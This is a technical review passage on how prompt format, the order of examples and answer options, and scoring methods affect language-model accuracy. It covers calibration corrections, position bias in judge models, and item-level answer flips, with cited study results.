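Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four labeled examples and tested each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With just two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the same two were reversed.

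Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases:

- **Majority label bias** is a lean toward answers that are frequent in the examples. In a test of factual knowledge with prompts such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples. Only 24.7% should have done so.
- **Recency bias** is a lean toward answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the majority.
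- **Common token bias** is a lean toward words that are frequent in the training data. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it (r = 0.67).

The three biases usually combine into a simple shift of the probabilities. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" such high probabilities that the usual 50% threshold produced many false positives. A 68% threshold would have given 94% accuracy, so the probabilities still separated positive from negative reviews, but the usual threshold was too low. The same may have happened on Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task.

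### Contextual calibration

If a shift is roughly the same for every input, a tester can measure it once and remove it. Zhao and colleagues call their method for this contextual calibration. They keep the instruction and examples as they are but replace the test input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give every label the same probability, so any difference between the labels is an estimate of the bias. The method divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the empty one:

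corrected score(label) = p(label | real input) / p(label | empty input)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" for an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. The corrected scores are 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. The review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, which counts as evidence of a negative review under the correction.

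The method needs no labeled data beyond the examples already in the prompt, and it adds almost no computation. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and four examples. Each figure is the average over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
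| Type of question | 60.2% (7.6) | 69.7% (1.4) |
| Whether one text implies another (CB test) | 45.2% (19.4) | 60.7% (6.7) |
| Sentiment of a film review | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |

The gains are large where the original results were poor or varied widely, and small where GPT-3 already did well. Accuracy fell in a few cases. The 13-billion-parameter version, for instance, dropped from 97.9% to 95.5% at extracting departure dates from flight requests when the prompt contained one example.

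No text is entirely without content, and the choice of the empty input affects the result. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs to reduce this dependence. Like likelihood scoring, calibration requires access to the model's probabilities. The models it was designed for are now obsolete, but later corrections for answer options use the same division.

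### Orders that suit one model only

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether an order of examples that works well on one model also works well on others. It should if the models share a recency bias and that bias fully explains the effect of order. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3, using four film-review sentences, two of each label, in all 24 orders. The GPT-2 version with 1.5 billion parameters scored above 90% with some orders, which is comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labeled sentences, and about 50% with others.

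Good orders of examples did not transfer between models. One that gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 gave 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the two sizes of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The rankings of the six possible label patterns, such as positive–negative–positive–negative, also differed between models.

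Larger models were steadier on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But it averaged 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Most of the failing orders led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration is a natural remedy for this, and it did raise accuracy considerably when Lu and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with two examples, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders. They therefore looked for a way to recognize good orders without labeled test data. The model first writes some new inputs of its own. For each order, a program then records what share p of these inputs gets each label and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are distributed:

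H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

When a model's predictions are split 90–10 between two labels, their entropy is 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for an even split. Choosing example orders that gave high-entropy predictions raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best orders, chosen with knowledge of the correct answers, reached 86.1%. The method suits tests in which the labels are about equally common. In a collection of mostly negative reviews, it would favor orders that produce too many positive labels.

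### Choosing examples compared with ordering them

Much of the later work on few-shot prompts has concentrated on finding good examples and treated their order as secondary. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) directly compared the effects of choice and order. They tested 14 open-weight models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. Each model then answered 500 test questions with each of the 100 resulting prompts.

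Li and colleagues measured the effect of order by calculating the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten orders of each set of examples, then averaging across sets. To measure the effect of selection, they held the order fixed and calculated the standard deviation over the ten sets. To make orders comparable between sets with different examples, they first sorted every set alphabetically, by label and then by text, and applied the same rearrangement to each.

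| Average standard deviation of accuracy | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | 1.97 points | 2.25 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 points | 1.98 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.57 points | 2.62 points |

Overall, the choice of examples had only about 14% more effect than their order. The difference was 9% on classification tasks and 46% on tasks with free-form answers, such as mathematics problems.

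These effects are much smaller than those in the 2021 studies. A standard deviation of 1.97 points corresponds to a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, if the accuracies follow a normal distribution. Part of the difference arises because 54.3% and 93.4% are extremes for one small model on one task, while Li and colleagues report averages. They also used 8 to 28 examples per prompt instead of four.

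Chance may explain some of the similarity between the effects of order and selection. Like Sclar and colleagues' median spread, the standard deviations in this experiment include an unknown amount of noise. Random flips on individual items add about equally to both standard deviations, making them look more alike than the underlying effects are. It is safer to conclude that order is worth testing than that it matters exactly as much as selection.

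A developer with enough labeled questions can search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a separate development set. On classification tasks, the best of 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order found on the test itself. An average order would already reach about 93% of the maximum if accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, since the best of 128 orders would then score about 75%. The orders also didn't transfer between tasks. The best order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did no better than a random order on the harder MATH test, and vice versa.

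### How much the order of answer options can matter

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question preserves its meaning unless an option refers to the others, as "both A and B" does. The best-known figure for the effect comes from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, who reported gaps of about 13% to 75%. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, without few-shot examples:

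| Test | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, gap | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (3 options) | 92.3% | 13.1 points | 64.0% | 74.1 points |
| Common sense (5 options) | 84.3% | 22.9 points | 72.3% | 43.1 points |
| Professional law (4 options) | 66.1% | 24.8 points | 48.6% | 50.6 points |
| High school chemistry (4 options) | 71.9% | 41.8 points | 44.8% | 66.5 points |
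| Abstract algebra (4 options) | 57.0% | 53.0 points | 33.0% | 70.0 points |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka calculated the gap by choosing the most and least helpful order separately for each question, knowing the correct answer, rather than by comparing two orders of the whole test. The upper figure is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one order, and the lower figure is the share it gets right in every order. A program that always answered "A" would score about 25% on a four-option test with randomly placed answers, but its gap would be 100 points. The gap measures how many answers depend on the order, and perhaps how far someone could manipulate a result. An ordinary tester who shuffles the options would see a far smaller change in accuracy.

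Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right. Order made a larger difference on tests where the model made more errors, and InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. Some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale", and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". The researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This evidence would be stronger if the article also gave the figure for questions on which order made no difference.

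Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, applied one rule to the whole test instead. They moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same place and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
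| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

When every correct answer was moved to option A, LLaMA-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had led by 14 points on the original test. The favored letter varied between models, even within families trained on the same data, so an uneven distribution of correct answers in the training text can't fully explain the preference.

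### A preference for letters or for places

A model that often answers "A" may favor the letter itself or the first option, which is normally labeled A. To separate these two possible causes, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They then removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text.

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias through recall. Recall for the letter A is the share of questions whose correct answer is A that the model gets right. An unbiased model has similar recall for every letter. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation of recall across the letters was 5.5 points with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The bias followed the letters when they were shuffled and mostly disappeared when they were removed. They concluded that the preference for letters was the main cause, while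 the preference for positions was real but irregular. They criticized Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for attributing the effect to positions without such a test.

However, removing the letters also changed how the researchers scored the answers. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and for the open-weight models the researchers compared the likelihoods of the full option texts. Some of the improvement may come from this change in scoring. *Look at the Text* (2024) made the related objection that research on letter bias had examined only the first token, so nobody knew whether the written answers of instruction-tuned models were biased in the same way.

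In October 2026, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, reached the opposite conclusion for two newer open-weight models. They used questions with 2 to 20 options, such as deciding what a bank customer's message is about, and read the probabilities of the letters without letting the models reason first. They counted how many answers changed when they moved the letters, the options or both:

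| Change to the list | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Options stay in place, letters change | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| Options move and keep their letters | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary shuffle | 20.0% | 11.9% |

Here, moving the options mattered more than changing their letters. The two studies used different models and different measures. Zheng and colleagues looked for a consistent preference, while Teng and colleagues counted every changed answer. The results do not necessarily conflict, because a model with no preferred position can still change many of its answers when the options move.

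### Estimating and removing the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which works whether the preference is for letters or for places. It assumes that the probability of a letter is a product of two parts:

p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter)

The prior is the model's general lean toward the letter, and the belief is how probable the model finds the option itself. PriDe estimates the prior without knowing any correct answers:

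1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5%.
2. Ask each question once per option, rotating the options so that each one stands under every letter once.
3. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter's average, so its content raises or lowers all the averages equally and cancels out.
4. Turn the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and average these over the sample. The result is the prior.
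5. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale.

For example, a model might be asked a question with two options, Tokyo and Kyoto. When Tokyo is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. When the options are swapped, it gives A (Kyoto) 0.4 and B (Tokyo) 0.6. The geometric means are 0.57 for A and 0.35 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.62 and 0.38. If the model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45 on another question, dividing by this prior and rescaling gives 0.43 and 0.57, so the answer changes from A to B.

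This is the same division as in contextual calibration, but the prior comes from real questions instead of an artificial empty input. Asking every four-option question in all four rotations and averaging the results takes four times as much computation as asking once, while PriDe with a 5% sample takes 1.15 times as much. Across 20 models from 2023 and earlier, PriDe reduced the bias more than averaging did when the computation budget was small. Most of the answers it changed had been given with low confidence. Simpler remedies did little for GPT-3.5. Telling it that the options were in random order left the standard deviation of recall at 6.1 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure only to 4.5.

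PriDe assumes that the order of the options does not affect the model's belief about each one. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It used questions with 20 options, of which three were serious candidates and the others had almost no probability when the model judged each option on its own. Rearranging only the unlikely options, while the three candidates kept their letters and places, changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, compared with 17.8% and 11.0% for a full shuffle. A preference for certain letters or places can't explain the changes that occurred when the candidates stayed in place, so a correction that subtracts such a preference can't remove them.

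Training also removes only part of the effect of option order. Teng and colleagues trained both models on 9,100 questions, with the options in a new random order each time. After three passes through the data, shuffling the options once still changed about 6% of the answers. Sorting the options alphabetically gives the same answer whatever order they arrive in, but the developer still has to make an arbitrary choice of sort order, and switching from A–Z to Z–A changed 7.2% of answers for one model and 8.5% for the other.

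Their own system, Prism-1, gives the model no information about the order of the options. It places each option in a separate block that starts at the same position after the question, and it blocks attention between the options. For each block, the model computes the probability that the option is correct, and the system compares these probabilities. Shuffling the options therefore cannot change the answer, and accuracy stayed close to that of the same models trained to pick letters (78.0% against 77.9% for Qwen, 79.5% against 80.4% for Gemma). However, the model cannot use one option to judge another, which would be a handicap for options such as "none of the above". The method also requires control over the model's attention, which commercial services do not normally give developers.

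### Option order in current services and reasoning models

Teng and colleagues also tested two commercial services built for quick decisions among listed options, and measured run-to-run variation separately. Shuffling the options once changed 4.7% of Jev 1.13's answers, while resending the identical question changed 1.3%. For Mercury Decide, the figures were 7.6% and 0.7%. Most of the changes after a shuffle therefore came from the new order. Between three and seven extra changes per hundred decisions is few compared with the older results, but a company that routes thousands of customer messages a day would notice them.

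Models that reason before answering appear much less sensitive to the order of answer options. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the five options in questions from the US law school admission test for eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no meaningful effect on accuracy. High accuracy limits how much order can matter. GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right in the usual order. If it did equally well after the shuffle, at most 2.4% of the questions could have changed between right and wrong. The two smallest models in the study scored only 56.7% and 63.2%, so many of their answers could have changed between right and wrong without affecting average accuracy, because the changes could cancel out.

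All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced the strongest of them. Still, the gaps of 50 points or more come from 2023 models and a measure that uses the worst order for each question, so they do not fairly describe what happens today when someone shuffles the options for a strong reasoning model.

### Position bias in judge models

A judge model that compares two answers is answering a multiple-choice question with two options, so it can be biased in the same way. The usual check is to ask again with the answers swapped and see whether the same answer wins. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied this check to 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama-3-8B. A judge that picked at random would be inconsistent about half the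 time, so the figure for Llama suggests a strong lean toward one position.

All three are small models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the strongest models then available. They showed each pair from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. The right-hand column below converts this distance into the share won by the position the judge favors.

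| Judge | Position bias | Wins for the favored position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 69.2% |

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found almost no position bias in the five judges it tested, but these results show that some recent models still have it. GPT-5.4 had a larger bias than the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini (0.013), so a tester cannot infer a low bias from a model's price or general ability.

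Position bias is an average, so it can miss unstable verdicts. A judge that chose the first answer on half the pairs and the second on the other half, whatever the answers were, would have a position bias of zero but fail the swap check every time. Repeating an identical prompt does not reveal dependence on answer order either. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest position biases, even though both had test–retest reliability above 0.95.

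A judge's position bias can vary greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a very large one when the model compared summaries. Its verdicts on 908 pairs conflicted after the order of the summaries was swapped. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of these pairs and the first answer both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142 pairs and leaned much less toward the second answer. GPT-4o-mini's bias even changed direction. The model mostly favored the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

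The quality of the answers may explain part of this variation. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which fits the finding that option order matters most when a model is uncertain. Two competent summaries of one article may be harder to rank than two chatbot answers. The studies also used different prompts to ask for the verdicts, so the task may not be the only cause.

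Position bias can also distort tests of the judges themselves. RewardBench, one such test, originally listed the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have received a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomized the order of the answers before using it.

Researchers often build the swap into their evaluations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 as a judge, counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders. This doubles the number of judgments and prevents an answer from winning because of its position alone, but it does not make the judge better at telling the answers apart. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 in the summary comparison, hundreds of pairs would end without a winner, so researchers who report only the wins should also report how many comparisons the check removed.

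## Whether the swings come from the scoring method

The difference in scores between two prompt layouts depends on both the model and the scoring method, as GPT-3.5's lowest scores in FormatSpread suggested. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the strongest challenge to the earlier findings on this point. They found large swings implausible because developers train chat models on many phrasings of the same tasks. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching.

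In 2024, *My Answer is C* found that first-token scoring is more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answer is. *Look at the Text*, from the same year, also found written answers more robust for every model it tested except Mistral, whose first tokens usually matched its text.

### Seven models, six tests and 12 templates

Hua and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels and reply format. In one, the model has to reply with a sentence that starts with "I have chosen option", while another numbers the options and ends in "Response:".

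The usual scoring method depended on the test:

| Test | Usual scoring method |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA, GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | Likelihood of each option, open-weight models only |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Share of words in common with the reference answer |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Extraction of the final answer and a check for mathematical equivalence |
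| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | None available |

For comparison, a judge model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's output, and marked whether the output matched the reference.

Hua and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 templates. They also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between these rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

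### Much smaller swings with a judge model

On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90%. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point with the judge. Llama 3.1's and Ministral's accuracy also varied much less with the judge, but the scoring method made little difference for Qwen2.

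The rankings became more stable too:

| Average rank correlation | Likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are stronger. They scored 94% to 96% on ARC-Challenge, while the open models scored 83% to 90%, so few templates could rank an open model above a commercial one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation among the four open models reached only 0.50, so a researcher choosing between them could still get a different order from a different template.

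The objection also applies to older models from the generation that Sclar and colleagues tested. For the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge did the scoring, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the remaining variation still corresponds to a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst templates. That is not far from the median spread of 7.5 points in FormatSpread, although the tasks and templates differ.

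### How scoring can create a swing

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a story is "50 years". Under one template the model writes "50 years" and gets full marks. Under another it writes "Fifty years", which is also correct but scores 0.5, because the NarrativeQA rule compares words and only one of the two matches the reference. If a template consistently leads the model to spell out numbers, the loss repeats across the test and looks like a drop in ability.

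Likelihood scoring has a different problem when a template asks for a sentence starting with "I have chosen option". The most probable next word is then "I", so comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may reveal little about which option the model would have named. This could be why Gemma-2's accuracy fell to chance under some templates.

On the multiple-choice tests, one method scored the probabilities of the options and the other scored a written reply. The large improvement on ARC-Challenge is good evidence that likelihood scoring misrepresents what these models write, but it can't show how often a rule misreads a written reply.

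The two scoring methods can be compared on NarrativeQA and MATH because a rule and a judge model can both be applied to the model's written answers. On NarrativeQA, which used only Llama 3.1 and the commercial models, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 with the rule to 0.87 with the judge. (The 0.59 is from the article's table, but its text gives 0.40.) On MATH, where the rule recognizes equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, so a well-designed rule can be as steady as a judge model.

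*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint makes models answer wrongly. In a run on synthetic questions, a strict scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. When the researchers deleted the markers and ran the same program again, all 800 answers were correct. The hint had only changed how often the model added the marker, so the apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points came entirely from scoring.

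Rescoring is harder to interpret when researchers also have to ask the question again. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, used exact matching, which marked correct answers wrong if they were worded differently. It then added a list of permitted answers to the affected questions and reran every model. The failures it attributed to reasoning fell from 168 to 77. Some models had probably known the answer and phrased it differently, but choosing from a list is also easier than recalling an answer, and the results don't show how much of the drop came from each effect.

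### Whether the judge is reliable

A judge that accepted almost anything would also produce steady scores. To rule this out, Hua and colleagues had three students grade 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The students did not know the study's purpose. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others.

The judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The lowest value, 0.67, came from NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with one another. This lower agreement weakens the evidence for the one large improvement that Hua and colleagues found when both methods scored the same text.

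A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge except when the tested model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so the judge can be a source of variation.

In a published reply, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked how sensitive judges are to the wording of their own instructions. They gave 25 judges 880 items, with two equivalent instructions for each item, and sent each instruction twice. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical instructions from its agreement across the two wordings:

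cost of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on repetition

If a judge gives the same verdict on 95% of repeated prompts and 90% of reworded ones, rewording has lowered its agreement by 5 points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

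*The Coin Flip Judge?* found something similar on a very small scale. Two equivalent judge prompts led to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini.

These results barely weaken the comparison by Hua and colleagues, who used the same judge prompt for all 12 templates of a test. Rewording of the judge's instructions therefore cannot explain differences between templates. Their judge also had a reference answer to compare with, whereas the judges in *JudgeSense* had to decide without one which statements were true or which summaries were coherent. The results matter more for anyone who adopts judge scoring as a general fix, because rewording the judge's prompt between two studies may change the scores.

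### Stable averages with changing answers

Although the averages were steady, the grades the students gave on individual questions sometimes changed with the template. On 80 of the 300 questions, the model was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other. The remaining 73% had the same correctness under all 12 templates. This share was highest on SimpleQA (88%) and lowest on GPQA Diamond (52%).

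Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But, as with shuffled answer options, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
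| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The standard deviation over the templates is zero, yet three of the five questions have item-level flips. Between any two templates, if a is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right,

change in accuracy = b − a

share of flips = a + b

Between templates 1 and 2, 20% of the questions change from right to wrong and another 20% change from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same although 40% of the questions flip. A tester who needs a model's average score can ignore these flips, but they matter to a user who asks one question in one wording.

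The figure of 73% makes the model look less stable than it would to someone comparing two templates, because each question had 12 chances to change. Hua and colleagues also report how well the templates agreed after correction for chance (Fleiss' kappa, κ), from which one can estimate the average share of flips between two templates. With p as the overall accuracy,

share of flips = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

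On ARC-Challenge, κ was 0.77. If Gemma-2 got about 90% of the sampled questions right, as it did on the full test, two templates would disagree on roughly 4% of them. On GPQA Diamond, κ was 0.67, so two templates could disagree on at most 16% of the questions, whatever the model's accuracy, because 2p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.5.

Some of these flips may not come from the wording. The human check did not measure run-to-run variation, which can occur even at temperature zero. On MATH, the templates also differed in their few-shot examples. The percentages are rough because each test had 50 questions.

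### Other evidence of item-level flips

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a measure in which opposite flips don't cancel out. It calculates, for each question, the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then averages these shares across questions. In the invented table, questions 2, 3 and 4 each have two conflicting pairs out of three, so the score is 0.40. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model with a score below 0.1 robust. They used a language model to extract the answers on MATH so that these wouldn't be misread, and the eight models they tested were still sensitive to the prompt.

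Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. Four judge models graded the answers to factual questions, and a program that treats 0.25 and 1/4 as equal compared the answers to mathematics problems. Faghih and colleagues then compared the result for the original wording with the most frequent result over all wordings:

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most frequent result | Questions with a different result |
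|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% |

On MATH-500, as many of GPT-4o's answers changed from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct. The percentages for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are harder to interpret because the judges used three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B almost never answered a SimpleQA question correctly, so at most 1.7% of the questions can have changed to or from correct. Nearly all the other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. The summary's statement that up to 23% of questions alternate between correct and incorrect is therefore too strong for the factual tests.

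Imperfect paraphrases also account for some of the changes. Human annotators agreed with the automatic equivalence check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of changed results on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but hardly moved for Llama-3-8B (13.7% to 13.1%). Accurate paraphrases thus change strong models' results less often than the main results suggest, while weaker models remain unstable under the stricter check.

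Newer models show the same cancellation after a correction for run-to-run variation. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before each question. They collected 20 answers per question with this padding and 20 without it, had a judge model grade them, and subtracted the difference that chance alone would produce. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four tests. But on GPQA, its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by 4.9 points on average.

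The changes were concentrated in a few questions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points overall, but it lost an average of 26 points on the worst-affected 10% of questions. These figures do not estimate how often a paraphrase changes an answer, because the prompts were padded rather than reworded and the models ran with little or no reasoning. They do show that scores on individual questions can change a lot even with judge scoring and a steady average.

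The average is also a poor guide for choosing a prompt. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared candidate prompts for a clinical task on Llama 3 70B. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates across three paraphrases, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable.

### Answers that a program cannot read

A second reply to Hua and colleagues concerns software that acts on a model's output. Suppose a company's program forwards customer messages to the department that the model names, and expects a single word. The model writes "billing" with one template, but "This message is about billing." after a small edit to it. A person or a judge model would accept both answers, but the program can't match the second to a department. The message isn't forwarded, which is a failure for the company even though the model identified the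 right department.

Researchers disagree about how to count unreadable answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of choosing between models, counts them as wrong, so that a model can't benefit from having them left out. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends unreadable multiple-choice answers to a judge and excludes those that remain unclear. The first rule better reflects how a model would perform in a program that accepts only one answer format, while the second gives a better estimate of the model's knowledge.

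Some answers that a scoring program can't read would be useless to a person too. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses by hand and found that its program had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them. The extraction failures included contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endlessly repeated characters. The study counts these as real faults of the model but leaves them out of its accuracy figures, so those figures understate how often a user would be left without an answer.

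Much of what Hua and colleagues argue holds even if the second reply is right. A misformatted answer is not evidence that the prompt's wording took away an ability, and developers can guard against such answers with ordinary engineering. The company's program can check each answer against its list of departments and ask the model again if nothing matches. It can also enforce the format by allowing, at each step, only tokens that keep the answer valid, so the model could write "billing" but could not begin a sentence with "This".

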